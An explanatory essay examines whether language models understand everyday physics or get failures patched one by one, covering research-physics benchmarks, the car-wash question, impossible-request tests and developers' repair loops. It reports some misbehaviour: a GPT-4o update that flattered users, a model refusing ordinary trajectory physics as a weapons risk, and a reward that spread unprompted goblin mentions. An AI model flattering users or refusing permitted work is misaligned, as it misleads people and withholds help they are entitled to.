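
The best current evidence for general ability comes from research-level extensions of textbook physics. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 57 new problems, and those at research level remained mostly unsolved. But by October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had given five AI agents 50 research calculations with unpublished answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.

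Specialists contributed the problems, which cover fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A leading expert without AI would typically need about a day or less for one of them, and a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. The agents could run programs and search the web, but they had no hints. To make grading automatic, Chandra and colleagues turned each answer into numbers that would be hard to guess. Each agent attempted the whole set once with web access and once without:

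| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first, but when the contributors checked, they found that Astra was right and their own solutions were wrong. Faulty answer keys may also have made earlier models look worse than they were. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and near-maximum scores.

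A model can't have memorised an unpublished answer from the literature, but the method for reaching it may be well known. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions. For example, one paper dealt with black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem asked for the corresponding result in four dimensions. A solver has to recall or find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically without making errors at the points where they become singular. The published method is nearly all the solver needs. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. Because scores changed so little without web search, they think the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

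Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out every leak. But leaks would have to be very widespread to explain 49 right answers out of 50.

Adapting a known method to new conditions is still transfer, which correcting individual failures would not produce. On the black-hole problem, the weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, used the published five-dimensional formulas even though the question was about four dimensions, while Astra made the necessary changes. OpenAI is unlikely to have found and corrected failures on 50 specialised, unpublished problems. It may well have trained its models heavily on calculations with checkable answers, which would improve performance on this whole class of problems but help much less with questions about errands.

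A correct number also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026) makes this point about theoretical physics, using a benchmark that separates reproducing published results from deriving new ones under changed conditions. It attributes some of the remaining failures to missing arguments.

### Problems that leave the decisive fact unsaid

Sceptics can reply that a research calculation is easier than an errand in one respect, because whoever writes the question has already decided what matters and included it. In the car-wash question, the entire difficulty is working out what matters. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about research, where a physicist has to build a theory and choose a question long before there is anything definite to calculate.

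The reply is a little too strong for these 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues deliberately supplied values for irrelevant quantities along with the relevant ones. The black-hole problem was terse and left out the equations needed to solve it. One problem uses notation that a person could not interpret without looking up an earlier paper. Astra therefore filled in many unstated facts correctly.

The calculations do contain a signal that something is missing. Their technical terms point to a particular literature, so a solver who doesn't recognise them knows there is something to look up. "Walk or drive?" has no such signal. It seems complete, and the distance of 50 metres suggests the wrong answer. A more convincing version of the reply is that success at research physics shows a model can supply missing facts when the wording indicates where to look, while the car-wash question tests whether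 it can detect that a fact is missing without that help.

Two of the results suggest that this weakness extends beyond errands. With web access, Opus 5.5 solved one problem using the starting conditions from a related paper, although the prompt specified different ones. It relied on a familiar case instead of the actual question, much as models focus on the short distance in the car-wash example. The only problem that no agent solved showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, so the agents had to infer a rule instead of applying one. However, this is only one problem, and its solution depended partly on a loose reading of the prompt.

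The dates also limit the comparison. The four assistants that recommended walking were the February 2026 versions, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra solved 49 of Chandra and colleagues' problems, but they did not ask it about errands, so their results don't show whether it would recommend driving to the car wash.

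## The case that models know the physics but do not always use it

A model could excel at research physics and still fail at questions about errands if it had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it. In Wu and colleagues' explanation of the car-wash failure, the model knows that the car has to be at the car wash, but the figure of 50 metres leads it to compare distances and answer without using that knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers, gives the same explanation for models' average score of 40% on its questions about unstated physical constraints.

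The view also makes a claim about training: pretraining supplies the knowledge, and feedback on a failure mostly changes when the model uses it.

If models know the physics but do not always use it, a model that fails an errand should still get the underlying fact right when someone asks for it alone. It should often get the fact wrong if models lack general knowledge of objects and developers fix failures one at a time. LeCun could accept that a model gets the fact right, since models can repeat facts that are common in text. He would find it harder to accept the first view's other prediction, that teaching a model to check whether a plan can work would also fix its failures on errands with objects that nobody trained it on.

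On the general-ability view, a model fails because it has too little ability, so the remedy is a better model. But if the model has the knowledge and does not use it, rewording the prompt can be enough to fix the failure.

### Impossible requests surrounded by numbers

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described. Each request contains six irrelevant numbers on average. In one, the user wants to move 300 kilograms of fine sand 120 metres in an open funnel, and asks how many trips the job needs and what they will cost. The request gives the funnel's dimensions, a limit of 8 kilograms per load, the worker's pace and a price per trip. The right response is that the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

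The funnel is an example of a missing prerequisite (195 requests), where a tool lacks a property the job needs. In an environmental mismatch (164), the surroundings stop a tool from working, as when an expedition plans to navigate by compass in a very strong magnetic field. Temporal and physiological violations (301) include a plan to study the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam whose results are already out. Rule mismatches (485), such as paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens, are the largest group and concern institutions more than physics.

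Wu and colleagues gave the requests to 12 models. A judge model counted a trap as avoided only if the response identified the impossibility and declined to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and eight models stayed under 30%:

| Model | Avoided, all traps | Avoided, missing prerequisite | Avoided, rule mismatch | Noticed early but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 30.3% | 63.1% | 13.5% |
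| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 52.8% | 46.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 51.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 25.1% | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 24.1% | 27.0% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 19.5% | 24.7% | 16.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 9.7% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 33.2% |
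| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 6.2% | 11.1% | 23.8% |

Every model except GPT-5.5 did worse on missing prerequisites than on rule mismatches, so the overall figures overstate most models' physical sense.

The last column counts responses that identified the problem early but still carried out the request, which shows that a model can identify a constraint without acting on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the problem early in about 48% of requests (the avoided ones plus those in the last column), compared with 40% for the older DeepSeek-R1, but it avoided fewer traps. Some of the compliant responses may have been reasonable. For example, a reply could count as a failure even if it warned about the funnel and suggested blocking its outlet before calculating that the job needs 38 trips. The breakdown of failures by type is also approximate, because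 the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 imply a total of about 111%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They selected requests that caused failures. One of four strong models tried each draft, and if it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. A draft could enter the benchmark only if it caused failures consistently over five repeats. The four models were also among the 12 tested, so this selection probably put them at a greater disadvantage than the other eight.

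Models avoided fewer traps when a request contained more numbers, which fits the idea that irrelevant details distract them. But requests with more numbers may also differ in other ways.

### Asking for the fact without the task

In a second stage, Wu and colleagues returned to the cases in which a model had noticed the problem early but complied. They did this for four models and asked again in three ways. A soft hint warned that the task might contain an impossible premise. An explicit warning told the model that it did contain one and asked the model to find it. The last version dropped the task altogether and asked only whether the underlying statement was physically realistic, and why. These are the shares of cases in which the model now gave a sound answer:

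| Model | Fact alone | Explicit warning | Soft hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 95.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from suppressed knowledge, not missing knowledge. The recovery rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the retest covered only failures in which the model had already pointed out the problem, which showed that it knew about it. These cases made up only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's failures and three-fifths of GLM-5.1's. The retest left out the failures in which the model never mentioned the problem, and those were the ones that could have revealed missing knowledge.

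Wu and colleagues also reran the whole benchmark on two models with an added instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's physical requirements. GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. The share of requests in which GLM-5.1 never raised the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.4%. The instruction contains no facts about funnels or compasses, so GLM-5.1 must have had nearly all the relevant knowledge already. It still failed on more than 40% of the requests, mostly after noticing what was wrong.

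Every SaliTrap request is impossible, so a model that had become more likely to reject any request would also score better. This is a real concern because Li and colleagues found that gains from similar prompts mostly disappear when the tests also include cases without the constraint.

### Two experiments on the car-wash question

Heejin Jo tested how much a prompt alone could change the answer to the car-wash question, with the distance set at 100 metres. The experiment in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* used a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 2025. That was five months before the question went viral, so the model can't have learned the answer from the discussion. Jo ran 20 trials with each prompt:

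| Prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0% |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| The role, plus instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The role, the instructions and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

Giving the model facts, such as that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, helped much less than making it state the task before it chose an action. The instructions to state the task don't mention cars, so the model supplied the missing constraint itself. This is good evidence that it had the knowledge. The improvement can't be the result of a patch, since nobody had changed the model.

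Under the prompt that scored 85%, all 17 correct answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Jo infers that writing down the task leads the model to take the constraint into account. But a model that writes "get your car to the car wash" has already done that, so the wording may be a sign of success rather than its cause.

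When the model got the bare question wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials, though the follow-up question almost reveals the answer. In about a tenth of all failures, the model mentioned that the car had to be there and still recommended walking. In one response, it told the user to walk there and then drive the car through the wash bay.

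The same method did much worse inside a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the short prompt. Jo then put the instructions inside the prompt for InterviewMate, a job interview coaching tool, which is more than 60 lines long. The model was right in 0% of 20 trials with one user profile and 30% with another. The first experiment had begun because InterviewMate seemed to answer the question correctly, but Jo now withdrew the suggestion that the experiment's results applied to the product.

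Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one separate test, the model did begin with "Walk", then worked out that the car had to go, and ended by recommending driving. If that were the usual pattern, most failed answers should have mentioned the constraint somewhere, but none of the 20 answers from the profile that scored 0% did. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, and the experiment didn't test these instructions separately. It also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so the method may have contributed little to the perfect score with the short prompt.

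Both experiments used one question and models from one company. They still show that instructions unrelated to a fact can affect whether a model uses it.

### What it means to have the knowledge

Psychologists distinguish between having a memory and being able to retrieve it, which Tulving and Pearlstone called availability and accessibility in 1966. A word on the tip of someone's tongue is available but temporarily inaccessible. The person can't say it, but can reject wrong suggestions and often guess its first letter. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) applies this distinction to language models.

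*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities when discussing how models reason about other people's beliefs. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the relevant fact internally without that representation affecting what it does. Wu and colleagues' results on GLM-5.1 suggest that both kinds of unused knowledge occur. Telling the model to check the task made it notice almost every trap, but noticing often did not change its response.

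Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked inside two open-weight models for a gap between knowing a constraint and using it. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a hidden constraint applied to a question. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then recorded each model's activity on a version of the question that stated the constraint, and copied part of that activity into the same model as it processed a version that left the constraint out. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

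These results are weaker than the title suggests. The probe compared questions with rewritten versions in which the constraint no longer applied. Li and colleagues found that only 4 of 100 such pairs in the source benchmark were nearly identical, so the probe may have picked up differences in wording. The copied activity came from a prompt that supplied the fact, so it shows that a stated constraint can influence Qwen3-14B's answer, but not that the model had worked out the constraint itself.

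*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar gap in medical cases. A classifier read the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B and scored each case for hazard. In pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case, it gave the hazardous case the higher score 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things, so subtracting them means little. The classifier was also trained on labelled cases, and may have learned to use information that the model never uses.

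A model that can state a fact but doesn't act on it has learned the fact but not the principle, if learning a principle means getting right answers across new objects and wordings. GLM-5.1 can explain that sand runs out of an open funnel and still plan trips to carry sand in one. Similarly, a person can know the rules of chess but be unable to follow a few moves in their head, and nobody would say that person had learned to play well. The model may lack something general, such as a habit of checking plans, in which case one repair could cover many facts. Or it may lack a separate link between each fact and the situations where it applies, and developers would then have to repair failures one at a time even though the model knew all the physics.

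A model that uses a fact when prompted may not have known it already. If the prompt states the fact, it tests only whether the model can follow the prompt. The best evidence that a model knows a fact comes from prompts that leave it out, such as Jo's instructions to state the task and Wu and colleagues' instruction to check the requirements.

### Whether post-training selects or adds

The claim that feedback mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge is part of a wider debate about reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes training as eliciting an ability if it only makes the model more reliable at things already within its reach, and as creating one if it brings new things within reach.

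Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the best-known argument for elicitation. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has probability *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

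A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

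They conclude that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's worked answers (distillation), however, let a model solve problems it could not solve before. Distillation is also part of post-training, so even on their evidence, it is too broad to claim that post-training only selects among solutions a model can already produce.

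Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea more directly. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each thinking model, and found adjustments to the base model's internal activity that produced each kind. The base model then wrote the solutions, while signals from the thinking model determined when to apply an adjustment. For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improvement on mathematics problems, although it changed only 5–12% of the tokens. For distilled models it recovered 11%. However, all four reinforcement-learning models came from one family, and Venhoff and colleagues fitted the adjustments to the thinking models' own text, so the adjustments may contain some of what training had added.

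In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a small model knew. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and two kinds of problem, each suited to a different method. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Models that had seen both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method to use for which problem. They also got better at carrying out the methods, but no new method appeared.

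The evidence against pure selection comes from combining skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two operations separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. Qu then ran a similar test on three small models, using operations on five-digit strings. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a combined test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left two at zero and raised the third to 48%. Before this training, the third model had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward.

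After training on just 100 examples of combined problems, one of the models that had been stuck at zero solved 6% of problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The share it could solve within 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%. The training therefore brought new problems within the model's practical reach, rather than only making its occasional successes more frequent.

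*OMEGA* (2025) found less of this in mathematics. Reinforcement learning strengthened separate skills, but models mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the choice of training tasks partly explains this. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills was not always enough for models to combine them. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final answers are rewarded, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many attempts in the worst case.

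These results support a qualified version of the claim. Reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model can already do, but it can combine known skills into new solutions if the model first succeeds occasionally. Most of the experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so they do not establish a firm limit on what the leading developers can achieve.

The difficulty of the car-wash question may lie in combining two facts, that the car must be at the car wash and that walking leaves it at home. Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 of Jo's trials on the bare question, so reinforcement learning on that question alone might have had few correct answers to reward. When told to state the task first, the model answered correctly in 17 of 20 trials, and a developer could train on such answers.

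But none of these experiments on training involved everyday physics, and Wu and colleagues tested only fully trained assistants. Their results show that the assistants had knowledge they did not use, but not that this knowledge came from pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to test a base model on the SaliTrap facts and errands, with many attempts at each, and repeat the test after each stage of post-training.

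## What developers do when a failure is reported

A developer who learns that a model recommends walking to the car wash could train it on that question, train it on many similar errands, or wait for general improvements to fix the problem. Developers have documented all three approaches. Their most detailed accounts concern invented facts, conversations about mental health and a habit of mentioning goblins. No developer appears to have published a detailed account about everyday physical reasoning.

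### The repair loop

Developers collect failures, obtain better answers, compare answers, retrain the model and check that nothing else has got worse. They can then repeat the process with the new model. OpenAI described an early version of this process in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

OpenAI took most of the prompts from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on a web page. It used at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another. If thousands of people had pasted in the same viral question, few copies would have reached the training data. About 40 contractors wrote good answers and ranked the models' attempts. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so a contractor who also forgot about the car could have taught the model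 to recommend walking.

OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. It could have repeated the process indefinitely with new comparisons from each new model, but most of its comparisons came from models trained only on worked examples.

The retrained model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including HellaSwag, which covers common sense about everyday events. OpenAI reduced these drops by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse in translation and on two reading tests. Without these tests, OpenAI might have improved the model's answers to customers while making its common sense worse.

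A developer can miss regressions it doesn't test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It began restoring the previous version three days after the rollout finished.

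Optimising for user feedback can also make the reward model less reliable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model in a consumer product. The twelfth got worse because its reward model had fitted the training conversations too closely. In one set of comparisons between successive versions, human judges preferred the newer one 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted 53.6–57.6%. A developer who relied on the reward model alone would have overestimated how well the repairs worked.

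### Invented facts in GPT-4

GPT-4 is a clearer case of developers using feedback to target a known weakness. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. For general questions, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong, along with additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models.

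For tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself. It wrote an answer, then listed anything it had invented. If it found something, it rewrote the answer and checked again, up to five times. Once it found nothing more, OpenAI kept the original and final answers as a pair, with the final one marked as better.

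OpenAI says its measures raised accuracy on factuality tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. Other things may have changed between the two versions, so the new comparisons may not account for all of the gain.

The self-checking method depends on GPT-4 identifying a mistake when asked about it directly. It could work for the car-wash question if, as Wu and colleagues' results suggest, models have often learned the missing fact. A model that hasn't learned the fact would mark its own wrong answer as correct. *APT* (2025), which describes preference training on a model's weak cases, found that the small model Llama-2-7B could not evaluate its own answers well enough and needed a separate assessor.

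### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a fix to ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. The company wrote guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. OpenAI then retrained the model, changed the product and measured the results.

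On an automatic test of over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, so unacceptable answers fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated a smaller fall of 65% in real conversations about mental health. The test may exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. OpenAI also built its new tests around cases where existing models did badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Choosing cases this way gives a new model more room to improve, much as retesting only GPT-3's failures did.

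Sometimes the right repair is to remove training data. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces these mentions to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The reward had favoured answers that mentioned these creatures, and the behaviour had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

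Developers often respond first by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some child-safety weaknesses in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by changing the Claude app's system prompt. It planned to address them through training in later models. So when an assistant starts answering "drive", its developer may have changed only the instructions. A new model may still answer "walk" because the correction came too late for its training.

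### One question, a family of questions or broad training

With the self-corrected pairs, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the failed questions themselves, because each pair used the prompt that had produced the invented detail. The conversations that users flagged probably led to similar pairs, but OpenAI does not say whether labellers compared answers to those exact prompts or to related ones.

Developers may train a model on **a generated family of similar questions**. They describe the weakness behind a failure, then produce new questions that test it. *ZenGen* (2026), a paper on social reasoning in language models, explicitly contrasts this with rewriting the failed questions. It sorts failures by the ability involved, looks for patterns, generates new questions that test the same weaknesses, and keeps those that seem useful for training.

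*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for a model that reads documents. The developers test the model, analyse its errors, collect or generate data for the weak areas and retrain. They started with roughly 2,000 samples per category, and they repeat the process until their benchmark scores stop rising. Because the benchmarks also guide the training, a high score on them is weaker evidence of how well the model reads new documents. A test built after training is more independent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which of its alignment tests were built after training.

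Developers can also generate tasks for reinforcement learning from failures. *APT* (2026) does this for an image generator rather than a language model. One AI agent writes a report on the generator's failures, and another turns the recurring ones into new training prompts. The first agent writes a new report after each round, so the prompts change as the generator improves.

A developer could easily adapt the method to errands, which none of these projects covers. They could label the car-wash failure "the object must be at the place of service" and have a model write hundreds of questions about bicycles, watches and broken laptops. The mix of questions would matter more than the number, and would have to include errands like the gift-card trip, where the object can stay at home.

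In **broad training**, developers improve a model's performance across a whole field, which may fix the reported failure without targeting it. Microsoft AI (2026) describes giving its MAI-Thinking-1 model extra training in science, mathematics and coding, followed by reinforcement learning with task-specific feedback. If that model answered the car-wash question correctly, better general reasoning could be the cause. InstructGPT's training was also mostly broad, because OpenAI drew its prompts from whatever customers asked.

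Many training programmes combine these practices. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that operates computer programs, whose developers reuse its attempts at tasks as training data. They use good attempts as worked examples and put weaker ones into an earlier stage of broad training. A failed task can therefore affect the next model even if nobody has written a correction for it.

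Demand for reinforcement-learning tasks has also grown. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, told Big Technology that more than half of the firm's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This suggests that developers are buying many specialised tasks, but it doesn't show how many were created in response to reported failures.

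### What developers have published about physical mistakes

OpenAI came closest to diagnosing a physical mistake in 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, then listed some sensible possibilities. OpenAI pointed out that the pumpkin would probably explode, and suspected that InstructGPT hedged because labellers had instructions to reward humility.

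InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. OpenAI thought the training data contained too few questions of this kind. It believed that prompts written to make the model fail could greatly reduce both problems, but it did not report trying this. The sock question resembles the impossible requests in SaliTrap. The best models still accepted those in nearly half of cases in 2026, so whatever developers had done about false premises by then had not solved the problem.

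A more recent OpenAI example involves textbook physics, but the failure was a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) shows a user asking for help with the trajectory of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the standard formula for range but declined to help hit a real target, because this could make a weapon more effective. GPT-5.3 Instant used the same formula and offered to build a detailed model. OpenAI had made the newer model less cautious and didn't need to teach it any physics.

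In the same announcement, OpenAI reports 22.5% fewer factual errors with web search, and 9.6% fewer without it, on conversations that users had flagged. It describes these conversations as a test and does not say whether it also trained on similar ones.

In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Marina Danilevsky, who manages language technology research at IBM, said that the car-wash question no longer worked because it was on Reddit and had "been learned". She was talking about language models in general, and didn't say that anyone had collected corrections for the question. If she is right, models learned the answer through contamination from public discussion rather than from targeted feedback. Her colleague Chris Hay gave another explanation, that the models that failed were typically smaller or had extended reasoning switched off.

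Danilevsky's claim was too broad if she meant every model. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) in March, the month after the question went viral. When the newsletter writer Nate put the question to GPT-5.4 Thinking, it wrote a long answer recommending walking, while Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended driving. The test was informal, but GPT-5.4 Thinking was a reasoning model, so its answer is also evidence against Hay's explanation as a general rule.

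In another informal test, DeepSeek's R1 failed the question and then passed after an update. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks says it is unknown whether the company fixed this failure deliberately. Developers use targeted feedback for some failures, but the public record does not show whether DeepSeek or the other assistants' developers used it for this one, because companies keep much of their training secret. OpenAI, for example, gave no details of how it built GPT-4's main dataset, citing competition and safety.

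### Why developers repair models this way

One reason developers correct an existing model instead of training a new one is that it takes much less computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the worked examples and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second.) The extra training used about 1.8% as much computing as the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that, for OpenAI's customers' requests, investing more in this sort of training was more cost-effective than training a larger model. The comparison excludes the contractors' pay. Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training since then, so the ratio is a poor guide to current models.

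Developers also need some fixes quickly. When GPT-4o began flattering people, OpenAI changed its system prompt within days and restored the old model in about 24 hours. Pretraining a new model would have taken far longer. Researchers have looked for quicker ways to make lasting corrections. Eric Mitchell described one method to Stanford HAI, called MEND, which alters only selected parameters. Large numbers of these edits can conflict, so his group also built systems that leave the model unchanged and consult a separate list of corrections. Such a list could hold the answer to the car-wash question, but it would help with the watch question only if the system matched it to the same correction.

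Targeted repairs also have measurable results, such as the rise in acceptable answers about mental health, whereas there is no agreed score for how well a model understands objects. Collecting another thousand corrections is therefore easier to justify than a more general change, even if the general change would eventually improve the model more.

Developers who use the loop don't necessarily believe that failures must be fixed one at a time. OpenAI wrote that having people supervise every task would be prohibitively expensive, so it was relying on corrections to transfer to other tasks. It was encouraged that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although the feedback used to train it contained little of either. The use of targeted feedback is therefore weak evidence for LeCun's and Marcus's view, because developers would also collect it if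 each correction helped with many other questions.

### World models as an alternative

LeCun hopes to replace much of this work with learned world models, which his company AMI Labs and several other groups are building. At Meta, he helped develop V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories not in its training data. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes a user can explore and change, and World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, works on models of three-dimensional spaces.

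A physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how objects move, is a simple example of the explicit world models Marcus favours. Programmers write the laws of motion into it, so it can calculate what happens to a cup on a pushed table without examples of one. But it covers only what they included, so an engine made for rigid objects would not predict that a paper napkin falls apart in lemonade.

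Either kind of world model could predict that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home. The system would reject this plan only if its goal was a clean car. If it took the goal to be getting the user to the car wash, walking would seem to work. The three wrong answers that Jo collected using the instructions to state the task all contained this mistake. A language model would probably still have to turn the user's question into a goal, and developers might need to correct its failures at that step in the usual way.

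## How to tell whether a repaired answer was trained in

In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 some questions it had previously answered badly, and got better answers. He wrongly concluded that OpenAI had corrected the mistakes overnight. His error is easy to make, because a changed answer looks much the same whatever caused the change.

### Gary Smith's retest of GPT-3

Smith writes in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* that he published some of GPT-3's answers in early January to show that it did not understand the world. He asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended, with a question about whether he had a TV. He also asked why Donald Trump's use of the word "great" on Twitter should correlate with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later, and got eight silly explanations.

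On 18 March Smith tried again. GPT-3 now advised against the stairs both times he asked and consistently answered that there was no known reason for the correlation. He also retried two of Marcus and Davis's prompts. In the new completions, the host with the wide table served dinner in the dining room instead of sawing the door in half, and the cigarette made the lemonade taste worse.

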